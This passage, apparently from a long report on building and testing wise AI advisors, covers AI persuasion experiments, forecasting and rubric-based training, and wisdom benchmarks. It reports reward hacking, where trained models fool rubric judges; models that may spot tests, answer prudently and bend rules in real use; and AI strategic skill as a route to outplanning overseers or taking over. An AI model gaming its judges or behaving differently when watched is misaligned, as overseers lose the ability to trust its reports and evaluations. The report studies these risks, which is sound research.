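A system that summarises experts has to decide how much weight to give their advice. In *Human aversion?*, Feng (2025) gave a language-model agent a prediction task with advice from both people and algorithms. The agent gave human advice too little weight and penalised people's errors more heavily than algorithms' errors. The bias grew when the advisors were identified as human or algorithm and the human's advice came second.

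Asking a model whom it trusts may not reveal how it treats expert opinion. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that all eight models tested rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms when asked directly. The average gap ranged from about 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to about 31 for Llama 3 70B, both models from 2024. A better way to learn how an advisor treats the volcanologists is therefore to see what happens to its conclusions when their opinions change.

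### Persuasion without judgement

Leaders who trust an advisor may still not act on its advice. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who consulted a chatbot rated its advice highly, but their donations didn't differ from those of people who consulted a person or nobody.

AI can have a much larger effect when it tries to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

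The human persuaders had several advantages. Some were selected through a tournament of 1,154 online workers. Others were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after studying the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

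| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best workers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. No human persuader's estimated effect was larger than the AI's average effect.

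The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and started almost immediately, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 51 words per message and made it wait as long as a human would, it only tied with the coached debaters.

Persuading people with information can still do harm. The AI argued for the position it was given and didn't choose which side to support. An advisor that had misjudged the volcano could just as quickly give the minister a long list of facts about the cost of evacuating, and she would have little time to notice which facts were missing.

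In the last experiment, which involved real money, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. This seems to conflict with Maier and colleagues' result, but their participants were talking over a decision with an advisor, while Hackenburg and colleagues' AI was trying to raise money. If this difference in purpose explains the results, the proposals have a serious problem, because systems that leave people free to decide may have little effect, while more influential systems may work by pushing people toward a particular choice.

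Neither experiment tested ministers, who have staff and hear from opponents. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Leong hoped that responsible groups could use wise AI to persuade reckless ones without manipulating them. He expected ordinary AI to become superhuman at persuasion first, and this has held up in written conversation.

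### What could earn trust

A record of past advice is the most familiar basis for trust. In Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, a talk from October 2025, Stuhlmüller imagines a label beside every person on social media showing how truthful they have been across perhaps 300 checked claims. Something similar would work for advisors. If an advisor were right on 270 of 300 claims, its true accuracy would probably lie between about 86% and 93%. But a record of factual claims can't show whether the advisor notices harbours, and large decisions are too rare to build up a record of their own.

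Audits can look for particular faults. Stuhlmüller suggests testing whether ChatGPT is more favourable to OpenAI than to other companies. An auditor could ask the same question about a merger twice, swapping the companies' names, and see whether the advice changes. Stuhlmüller also wants tests of sycophancy, of vague hedging, and of how easily a model gives way when a user raises an objection it should already have considered. Companies dislike looking bad on a public benchmark, so publishing the results would give them a reason to improve. Such an audit could catch an advisor that slants its answers in its maker's favour, but not one whose judgement is simply poor.

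The third basis is legible reasoning, which Delaney wanted in place of hunches that people must take on faith. Stuhlmüller gives the example of asking what would happen if California tried to secede. A version of his company's software that is still under development builds a table of possible outcomes, such as a defeat in court, federal suppression or a negotiated exit, and estimates the probability of each. Users can trace an entry to a quotation from a source and inspect the procedure that built the table. They can confirm that each quotation is genuine, but not that the list of outcomes is complete.

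Leong would train advisors to imitate different wise people. He expects users to treat the advice with some skepticism because the advisors will contradict one another, whereas people would be more likely to accept the word of a single AI "trained to be wise" without question. His method also makes mistakes easier to find, since it is easier to ask a living person whether they would really say something than to find out whether it is wise.

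The persuasion experiments suggest another safeguard. In the second experiment, the AI was 4.2 points less persuasive when its messages were short and slow. A government could impose similar limits on its AI advisors, or require them to argue against their own recommendations at equal length. However, a minister in a hurry would then get less information, and the amount of information an AI can supply is one of the main reasons to consult it.

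### Strategic skill as a danger

Advising on large decisions requires skill at strategy, which some people in AI safety suspect is one of the last abilities AI needs before it could take over the world. Building better advisors might therefore bring AI closer to being able to do so. Stuhlmüller, for example, would like AI to plan for an enormous tree of possible events and responses, much as the program AlphaZero does for chess. A system that could work out the best response to anything a rival government does could also work out responses to what its own overseers do.

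Defenders of AI advisors reply that these systems don't need speed or the power to act. A system that costs $10 an hour and takes a day to answer would suit a minister but be a poor tool for seizing power. Leong adds that wisdom may not require much raw intelligence, since the wisest people aren't all brilliant, so fairly weak models might be enough. He admits that OpenAI's o1, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer, made this less likely.

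Dai has asked whether AI can have good judgement in fields with little data without a large increase in its general abilities. Today's systems need far more examples than people do, which is a serious obstacle in geopolitics, though not in chess or programming. If the solution is AI that learns from a few examples as well as people can, that AI would be better at much more than giving advice. Another approach is to leave the models as they are and build better procedures around them, such as structured debates between several systems. These procedures would add less to the models' own abilities, though anyone could use them for other purposes.

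People could lose power even if their AI advisors never seize it. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* imagines that everyone has a personally loyal AI representative, and argues that this would help only a little. In its example, individuals hold 60% of the world's influence, while states and corporations hold 20% each. Those organisations would have AI too, and as they needed fewer workers and officials, they would have less reason to listen to the people the representatives speak for.

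## What a wise system could be trained on

Training an AI advisor requires a signal that marks one output as better than another. If wisdom means avoiding large-scale errors, the obvious signal is whether such errors happen. A developer could let a system advise on thousands of decisions and reward the advice that didn't lead to such errors.

### What outcomes can teach

Suppose that 1% of governments' big decisions end in disaster, and that a wise advisor would halve this to 0.5%. To find out whether an advisor achieves this, researchers could compare governments that consult it with governments that don't. The standard formula for the number of decisions they need in each group is

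n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two disaster rates, 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The test needs about 4,700 decisions in each group, with about 47 disasters in one and 23 or 24 in the other. If each group had 20 governments each making ten such decisions a year, reaching that number would take more than 23 years, and each decision might take several more years to judge.

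That would only test a finished system. Training is harder because the system has to learn from single decisions. A decision avoids disaster 99.5% of the time with the good advisor and 99% of the time without it, so one good result is almost no evidence about the advice. Learning from real results also has a practical problem. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* gives the example of a company that trains its customer service chatbot on live customers, who then suffer from its errors.

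Smaller mistakes are easier to count. If an advisor halved the rate of a minor error from 10% to 5%, about 430 decisions in each group would be enough to show it. But counting them helps only if systems that avoid small errors also avoid large ones. The health ministry that shortened its recorded waiting times would have scored well on most measures of small errors.

Subjects with checkable answers don't have this problem. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set. One reason for the rise is that a developer can check an answer to a mathematical problem in moments and repeat the process millions of times. Leong concedes that intelligence is much easier to train than wisdom, because developers can use problems with known solutions or simulators. He thinks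 they can use these for wisdom too, as long as they take more care.

### Leong's four approaches

In his other prize essay, Leong compares four ways to train a wise advisor without waiting for outcomes. He calls his assessments "hot-takes" and reports no experiments.

| Approach | What goes in | What developers reward | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Writing and conversations of people the developers think wise | Saying what that person would say | The developers choose badly, or the copy fails on new questions |
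| Direct optimisation | Examples of wise advice, and people's ratings of the model's advice | High ratings | The model learns what sounds wise to raters |
| Principles | An explicit theory of wisdom | Following the theory, in the opinion of raters | The theory has gaps, and raters can still be fooled |
| "Scattergun" | A fixed collection of sayings and anecdotes | Choosing the sayings that users rate highly | The sayings conflict or don't fit the situation |

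Leong sketches training stages for imitation. Developers start with a model trained on internet text and fine-tune it on cleaner text, then on good philosophical essays and serious discussions, then on everything they have from the people they chose. Finally, they make a separate version for each person. The stages can interfere with one another because wise people also make jokes and small talk, so he suggests labelling the serious material.

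The main attraction of imitation is that people can check a copy against the original. If developers train a copy of a dead diplomat on 400 of her letters, they can measure how well it predicts another 40 that they held back. If the diplomat is alive, they can also ask her the questions on which the copy is least sure what she would say. They can ask her to reconsider her contradictions and to write out reasoning she would normally skip. Leong adds that a model that learns to fool people about what the diplomat would say is less dangerous than one that learns to fool them about what is true.

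This is the best argument for imitation, but the test measures only resemblance, as in the experiment that copied Daniel Dennett. Developers also have to choose whom to imitate. Leong replies that direct optimisation involves the same subjective choice, made less visibly when developers select raters.

He prefers copying whole people to combining their best ideas, because principles that work together in one person's life may conflict with someone else's. In his example, the investor Warren Buffett could advise on becoming rich and the Dalai Lama on spiritual development, but wise advice for one path might be foolish for the other.

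Direct optimisation is the usual way to train a chatbot, and Leong considers it powerful and easy to do. He expects it to go wrong for wisdom because people dispute what wisdom is, need years to confirm it, and often don't notice their own assumptions. A rater may also approve a sentence that a later reader understands differently. "Don't act until you are sure" is good advice if it makes the city test the ground before it digs a tunnel, but the minister on the volcanic island might take it as a reason not to act until the volcano erupts.

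Training on ratings can reward advice mostly for sounding wise. Suppose an answer's rating is the sum of two scores, one for how good the advice is and one for how wise it sounds. Suppose also that the scores are independent and normally distributed, and that the second has twice the standard deviation of the first. If developers keep the answers with the highest ratings, on average only one fifth of the amount by which those ratings exceed the mean comes from better advice, because 1² / (1² + 2²) = 1/5.

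Leong doubts that anyone can complete a theory of wisdom. He suspects that even fifty years would be too short, since each new theory would expose large blind spots in the last one. Even with a theory, developers would need raters to judge whether the model followed it, which would bring back the problems of direct optimisation.

The scattergun approach would produce something like the proverb model, except that it would learn when to offer each proverb. A model that can only choose from a fixed list has fewer ways to manipulate its users. Letting it explain how a saying applies to the user's case would remove much of this protection, so Leong would leave the explaining to a separate model that is small or only lightly trained.

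AI Impacts published the judges' comments, which were more favorable to the comparison than to its conclusion. Saad praised the sustained effort to weigh rival proposals. Nguyen thought the overview could be a useful resource but was not convinced that imitation is the best approach.

### Datasets for component skills

Gabriel Recchia avoids the question of how to reward wisdom as a whole. In *Should we just be building more datasets?*, he proposes collecting examples of narrower skills that help people avoid large errors:

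- detecting false statements and outright errors
- detecting arguments that mislead without stating anything false, for example by leaving out inconvenient facts
- recognising that errors have built up somewhere in a long argument, even without finding them
- noticing harmful side effects of a plan

His summary for AI Impacts also mentions task decomposition, which means splitting a large job into parts that are easier to do and check.

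These skills can have ground truth even when wisdom doesn't, because the people who build a dataset can plant the errors. Recchia suggests asking a language model to insert subtle mistakes into arguments that are known to be correct, and to adjust the arguments until they appear to support a false conclusion. Researchers would keep the cases in which the model is fooled by its own argument, then look for ways to discover that something is wrong. For instance, someone who has solved an equation for x can put the value back into the equation. If the two sides don't match, the working contains a mistake.

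Recchia was unsure how to build a dataset that teaches models to notice side effects, the skill closest to the competition's idea of wisdom. He imagines business plans with a hidden harm. For example, a plan might include buying an amount of a rare mineral that sounds reasonable but is nearly the whole world's supply, which certain cancer treatments depend on. Whoever writes such a plan has already thought of the harm, so the dataset would teach models to notice the kinds of harm that its writers can imagine.

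He most wanted to know whether the skills carry over from one subject to another. A model could find errors well in mathematics and logic but poorly in economics or philosophy, and people should check for this before they rely on its criticism of its own philosophical arguments. Nguyen thought he should also have examined whether wisdom improves with more training data.

Recchia was already building some small datasets himself. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) presents one such collection, with expert-checked errors in long answers. The best models of the time already matched or exceeded the paper's conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets. The comparison with experts is rough, because people can disagree about exactly where an error lies even when they know both the right answer and the flawed one. But it suggests that models learn to detect errors, at least in medicine,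 science and mathematics, without a dedicated effort to teach them wisdom.

### From tomorrow's news to the next decade

Finnveden's essay for Forethought divides forecasts into those a few days ahead, those one to twelve months ahead, and those more than a year ahead. Outcomes to train on are plentiful for the first group, and there are none for the last.

Researchers have since built the lowest rung. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500 of them. A typical question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a narrow range. At 20:00 a model searches the web and gives a probability for each event. At 20:30 the next day the system looks up what happened, works out the rewards and updates the model. Three open models trained this way all became more accurate and better calibrated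 over successive rounds.

A system that learns from one-year forecasts can complete only one round of forecasting and learning a year, compared with 365 for a system that learns from one-day forecasts. Most developers therefore train on past events that the model hasn't seen. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used AI systems to turn about 248,000 news articles into forecasting questions, and 52,183 questions remained after several rounds of filtering. Many of them need a name as the answer, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine. A model can often guess the answer to a yes-or-no question correctly for bad reasons, but to answer an open question it has to think of the possibility first, just as the official with the metro tunnel had to think of the survey.

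Their results also show that a good scoring rule can be a poor training signal. Under their version of the Brier score, a calibrated model that gives its answer a probability of b can expect b² points. If the model raises its chance of answering a hard question correctly from 5% to 10%, its expected score rises by less than 0.01, so it has little incentive to explore such questions. When Chandak and colleagues added a point for a correct answer, the same improvement raised the expected score by almost 0.06. Their small model then matched much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration.

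Other teams report similar gains, mostly over short distances:

- *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on about 100,000 past questions, most of them synthetic. Its best combination of models had a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions, better than much larger models.
- Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model to search for its own evidence on more than 2,100 settled questions from Polymarket. Its calibration improved by 30% to 40%. Its score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, on 265 questions, is best read as a tie, though it cost about a twentieth as much to run.
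- In *AlphaBet* (2026), the median forecasts in the three sets of questions look 8, 10 and 6 days ahead.

Chandak and colleagues gave their model news only up to a month before each event, and a one-month gap is about where Finnveden's middle rung begins. They also found that the model's long-range predictions became more consistent with one another, although consistent predictions can all be wrong.

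To test methods of reasoning on the middle of the ladder, researchers need old questions and models whose training data doesn't reveal the answers. Finnveden would like competent models trained on nothing from the last three years, or even the last 30 or 300. He suggests training a model on text in the order people wrote it, so that the model at each stage has been trained only on text up to a certain date. Keeping out later information is hard because websites change after publication. Chandak and colleagues avoided search engines because both updated articles and the ranking of results can reveal what happened later. The 300-year version would also need a great deal of artificial text, and the models generating it would have been trained on modern text.

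The last step, from months to decades, is the least secure. Suppose researchers find that "expect things to stay as they are" is right 95% of the time over six months. If the chance of change stays the same, the rule will be right only about 13% of the time over twenty years (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). People could calculate this effect and correct for it, but other laboratory findings may fail over longer periods in ways that nobody can calculate.

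### Rubrics and AI judges

Han and colleagues criticise another forecasting system for rewarding the model's reasoning instead of its results, because this leaves a gap between the training signal and the goal. At the top of the ladder, developers have no choice but to reward reasoning. Finnveden therefore connects his proposal to scalable oversight, research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't check unaided, usually by giving the supervisors AI assistance. He also mentions two related problems: whether a strong model can learn the right lessons from a weaker supervisor, and how to get a model to reveal what it knows when no reward can be tied to its honesty.

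Since 2025 developers have tried a practical version of this in medicine and science, using rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

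Suppose a town council asks whether to sell its reservoir. The rubric might give a weight of 1.0 for mentioning drought, 0.7 for comparing a sale with a lease, 0.3 for stating the price per household, and 0.9 for avoiding false claims about the law. An answer that meets every criterion except the comparison scores 2.2 / 2.9, or about 0.76.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model with different signals and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors.

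| Training signal | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| The judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that had no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model that had a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped, and helped most when whoever wrote them had a good answer to work from, which developers lack when they train for wisdom. In a separate comparison, a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each question. That bodes poorly for Leong's principle-based approach, unless someone can also specify what the principles require in each case.

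A better score may not mean better answers. Gunjal and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge in training and in their main tests. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) checked such judges against a panel of three stronger models. It looked at criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as newly met by the trained model. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these judgments early in training and 65% later on. A typical mistake was to accept an answer that did only one of the two things a criterion required. With a stronger judge, the panel rejected between 15% and 21%, and the share did not rise during training.

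A strong judge did not solve the problem, because the rubric itself was incomplete. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it judged the same answers without them. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by about 1 point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. In the reservoir example, an answer that buried the drought among thirty lesser considerations would still earn full marks, but the council would get no warning.

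This matters a lot for wisdom, because avoiding large-scale errors depends mostly on what advice doesn't do. People can list what a good answer should mention far more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues used only AI judges for their main comparison and trained each version once, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings. They also showed only a correlation between the unbalanced rubrics and the drop in quality.

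Other studies support the same conclusion. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the score from a stronger judge rose and then fell, while the score from the training judge kept rising. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that even attempts to improve judges still depend on trusting them, and it offers a testbed in which researchers can plant a bias in the judge and watch the model learn to exploit it.

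The most hopeful results come from combining training signals. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded models using AI judgments instead of known answers. On questions that had known answers, this worked about as well as ordinary training until the models learned to fool the judge. Stopping early helped, as did including a small number of true answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which training on both checkable problems and rubrics worked better than training on either alone.

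A developer who wanted a wise advisor could train it on a mix of forecasts, planted errors and rubrics for open questions. The developer could use the forecasts and planted errors to check whether the judge had begun to reward nonsense about the weather or a medical diagnosis. These checks would not reveal whether it rewarded nonsense about a choice between a family's money and its relationships, unless a judge that is reliable on checkable questions is also reliable on open ones.

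### Can wisdom build on itself?

Leong hopes that training won't always depend on such substitutes. His idea of a "wisdom explosion" rests on the claim that wisdom makes it easier to gain more wisdom, because wiser people and systems can tell good advice from bad and notice which assumptions need questioning. He thinks the process needs a minimum level of wisdom to start, though perhaps not a high one. It may be enough that those involved aren't too ideological to escape their own way of thinking.

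Suppose that in each round a group of people and AI systems chooses between two successors to its current advisor, one a step wiser and one a step less wise. If the group picks the wiser one 70% of the time, it advances by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 steps per round on average. If it picks the wiser one only 40% of the time, perhaps because it is drawn to confident language, it goes back by 0.2 steps. Wiser groups choose better, so groups that start above 50% tend to keep improving and groups that start below it tend to keep getting worse. This agrees with Leong's view that a minimum is necessary. But a group that was getting worse would also approve of its own choices, and without outcomes to check them against, it couldn't tell whether it was above or below 50%.

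Developers can check progress more easily in an intelligence explosion than in a wisdom explosion, because they can test whether each new system's programs run. Even so, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion. It distinguishes between the quantity of data, its quality and its coverage of new knowledge and skills. A wise system could write any quantity of advice, and later versions might write better advice. But they couldn't supply the missing coverage, which is a record of what happens when people follow advice in situations that have never occurred. A wisdom explosion is therefore possible in principle, but the argument for it doesn't explain how anyone would know whether it was going in the right direction.

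Whether developers could improve wisdom faster than general ability is a separate question. The forecasting experiments are encouraging because small models caught up with much larger ones on one skill that matters for good decisions, without matching them in general ability. Chandak and colleagues also found that the improvement in calibration carried over to tests unrelated to forecasting. But forecasting questions have answers to train on, and nobody has shown a comparable gain in choosing the right question or weighing people's interests.

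Error detection is a more doubtful candidate. Recchia argues that if simple fine-tuning brings out an ability, the model already had it, and most of the risk was already there. He would change his mind if a dataset for recognising accumulated errors made models much better planners, because the dataset would then be adding a dangerous ability. Researchers could test this by measuring planning before and after training.

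Goldhaber raises the possibility that trustworthy advisors take longer to build than smarter systems. This is likely because good training signals are harder to get for advice than for mathematics. A developer can train a better mathematician on millions of problems with known answers, but training a better advisor requires writing rubrics, finding reliable judges and continually checking that the model hasn't learned to please them.

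## Testing language models for wisdom

A developer who trains an AI advisor on forecasts, planted errors and rubrics still has to find out whether the training made it wiser. Many proposals for testing language models borrow the methods psychologists use to measure wisdom in people.

### How psychologists score people

A typical test describes a dilemma and asks someone to reflect on what to do next. Raters then score the reflection against criteria the researchers chose beforehand. Suppose a man has fallen twice but refuses to leave his house. One participant writes that he should obviously move in with his daughter because it's safer. Another writes that nobody knows yet why he fell, that he may dread losing his independence more than falling again, and that the daughter should talk to his doctor first. The second participant scores higher, even if both recommend the move.

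The criteria for wisdom depend on the theory behind the test. As *Imagining and building wise machines* explains, the Berlin Wisdom Model treats wisdom as expertise in the important and difficult matters of life, combining knowledge, for example about human nature, with attention to context, differences in people's values and uncertainty. Grossmann's research on wise reasoning has inspired a slightly different list, which in *Awe and Wise Reasoning* includes intellectual humility, sensitivity to context, combining different perspectives and considering long-term consequences. People's wisdom also varies a lot from one situation to another, so a single dilemma reveals little about how wise a person is.

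*Intellectual humility is reliably associated with constructive responses to conflict* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports that people with higher intellectual humility scores responded more constructively to conflicts with friends and family and to conflicts at work. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) adds that these scores correlate with seeking information and evaluating arguments. It also notes that people may overrate their own humility when asked about it, and that a polite reply in a disagreement may only show a wish to avoid conflict. These findings don't show that high scorers avoid large-scale errors, which is what Cotton-Barratt meant by wisdom.

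### Adapting the tests for models

A test that works for people may not work for AI. In the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, the example is the bar exam: a student who passes has probably acquired the knowledge and reasoning that legal practice requires, but a model that passes has only shown that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions. AI researchers nevertheless tend to report a benchmark score as if it were the ability being tested, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

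Johnson and colleagues suggest starting with the psychologists' dilemmas but writing new, detailed variants, because the originals appear in training data. The father who won't leave his house might become a retired pilot who won't stop flying. They would have raters score the reasoning as well as the decision. Other models could do the rating, provided that their scores converge. Some dilemmas would concern the AI's own conduct, such as whether to carry out a debatably unethical request. They also want AI to enter real use slowly, because they don't think any test can replace experience in the real world.

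### Asking models about themselves

The easiest test to run is a questionnaire. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) reports 44 complete runs across nine families of models. The models scored highest on practical wisdom, averaging 90.4 out of 100, and the families differed by less than ten points. This could mean that all the models are very wise or that the questionnaire doesn't distinguish wiser models from less wise ones. Visitors to the project's website can compare themselves with the models, but the site doesn't store their answers, so it can't provide a human average.

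*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared models with human experts on assessments of neurodevelopmental disorders and gave both groups a questionnaire about intellectual humility. The models averaged 41.4 points and the experts 29.0, but higher scores were not associated with more consistent decisions in either group. The models had evidently learned to answer a questionnaire as a humble person would, which is a much smaller achievement than knowing when to doubt a diagnosis.

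### MoReBench

The largest of these tests, *MoReBench* (2025) by Yu Ying Chiu, Michael Lee and colleagues, grades what models write about 1,000 moral dilemmas. In about 59% of them, the model advises a person, for instance on whether to eat a bad meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In the rest, the model must decide what to do itself, such as whether, as a research agent, to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

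Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each scenario. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, with negative weights for things a good answer should avoid. A second expert reviewed every list. Regardless of which option the model chose, the graders check whether it identified the relevant considerations, reasoned clearly, weighed the considerations against one another, helped the user and avoided harmful advice.

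Chiu and colleagues chose an open language model, GPT-oss-120b, to do the grading. It reproduced the human experts' decisions almost as well as GPT-5 at about an eightieth of the cost. The table gives the share of criteria satisfied by the reasoning that models wrote before their final answers.

| Model | Considerations identified | Clear reasoning | Considerations weighed | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
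| GPT-5 (high) | 55.9% | 59.6% | 51.5% | 67.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8% | 48.4% | 43.3% | 32.3% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1% | 33.6% | 26.9% | 29.4% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0% | 71.0% | 64.7% | 63.1% | 84.2% |
| Average of 14 models | 52.7% | 53.6% | 47.9% | 50.1% | 81.1% |

Models avoided harm much more reliably than they weighed considerations. Claude Opus 4.1 scored poorly on helpfulness because it tended to recommend a nuanced compromise without saying what to do. Comparisons between companies are less reliable because the makers of closed models usually publish only a summary of the reasoning, which is less likely to satisfy a criterion than complete reasoning like Qwen's.

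Longer answers have more chances, so Chiu and colleagues also report a version of the score that corrects for length:

corrected score = score × 1,000 / average length in characters

A model that scores 60 with 3,000 characters gets a corrected score of 20, while one that scores 45 with 1,500 characters gets 30. The correction can also favor brevity too much. A model that scores 30 with only 500 characters would get 60 and beat both.

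The nearest thing to a human baseline comes from a check on the criteria. Expert philosophers wrote answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, making some answers deliberately poor. The criteria distinguished good answers from poor ones and didn't favour either side of a dilemma. The best answers for one side scored 0.53 and those for the other side 0.55, both well short of a perfect score.

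### What it means for raters to agree

These tests rely on people to judge the answers, so the raters need to agree. Suppose two raters read the same 100 answers and each calls 70 wise.

| | Second rater: wise | Second rater: not wise |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: wise | 60 | 10 |
| First rater: not wise | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 answers, which sounds good. But two people who handed out the label at random, 70% of the time, would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of answers. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the raters covered:

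kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two raters each call 90 of 100 answers wise and agree on 80, the agreement expected by chance is 82%, so kappa is −0.11. In MoReBench, two experts judging whether answers met the criteria had a kappa of 0.75, which is strong agreement.

Percent agreement can be misleading when the trait being rated is rare. *Chrysalis* (2025), which studies AI in education, used GPT-4o to detect intellectual humility in learners' messages, citing earlier research in which the model agreed with people more than 80% of the time. When learners taught an AI instead of being tutored by one, GPT-4o detected humility in only about 10% of their messages. A rater who never detected any would agree with GPT-4o on about 90% of those messages.

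A high kappa doesn't prove that the raters are right. Two raters who both admire long answers will agree. The 0.75 in MoReBench shows that experts agree on whether an answer meets a criterion, but not that they agree on whether the criterion is good.

### Faulty models or faulty criteria?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that many of the criteria were not good. They first had models write criteria for dilemmas, as the philosophers had done. On 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the human lists. Lists by four small models covered 81% to 86%, though those models' ordinary answers to the same dilemmas had scored only 53% to 58%. The models could evidently list many considerations that they left out of their answers.

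Zhu and Lazar then checked the human criteria against MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, and found that 44% broke it. In the case of the father, "honestly tells the daughter that he may fall again and explains how this affects the choice" would be too specific, and "considers the risk of another fall" would be better. After they rewrote the faulty criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

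This shows that the original scores depended partly on the wording, but not that the models reason well, since removing the stricter requirements makes almost any test easier. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. A test with that result probably measures whether answers mention the usual considerations, which is no longer hard. Zhu and Lazar say that such criteria can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the considerations. They also point out that nobody has given people the same task, so a score of 60% could be above or below the human level. The expert answers in MoReBench cover only 30 dilemmas, too few to settle this.

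Another of their findings has a similar weakness. The models' lists contained more than twice as many unique considerations as the human lists. Most of the extra ones concerned "practical wisdom", such as balanced framing and concrete steps, or humility about what one knows. People more often added particular consequences, such as damage to someone's career. If models wrote the criteria for future tests, the tests would reward qualities that models already display. GPT-5.4 helped decide which considerations were unique, and it also had the highest ratio in favour of its own list.

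### Advice that people find wise

Researchers can avoid setting criteria by asking people which advice they prefer. In a study by Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly above that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Zhu and Lazar cite this result as evidence that a model can rival an expert in *perceived* moral expertise.

Perceived wisdom matters for an advisor because people are unlikely to follow advice that strikes them as foolish. But the raters saw only the advice, so they couldn't tell what happened to anyone who took it or how the model would have answered a slightly different question. Zhu and Lazar mention research by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Each of those judgements might look wise on its own, so readers would notice the problem only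 by comparing them.

### Leaks and recognised tests

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) warns that as training data takes in more of the internet, it is increasingly likely to include benchmark questions or close variants of them. Suppose a model has seen 30% of a test's dilemmas and scores 90 on those and 60 on the rest. Its overall score is 69, which overstates its ability by 9 points. Chiu and colleagues plan to keep half of MoReBench private for this reason. Writing new variants of the questions also helps, as Johnson and colleagues suggested.

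With wisdom tests, a language model's training data can include the scoring criteria as well as the questions. The Berlin model, for example, rewards attention to values and uncertainty, and a language model trained on the literature about wisdom tests can mention both in every answer. Testing it on new dilemmas doesn't prevent this. People can learn to do this too, but few have read as much of that literature.

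Models may also notice that they are being tested. This matters most for dilemmas about the AI's own conduct, because a model that recognises a question about bending the rules as a test can give the prudent answer and still bend them in real use. Tests are becoming harder to disguise as models improve.

### A test that changes partway through

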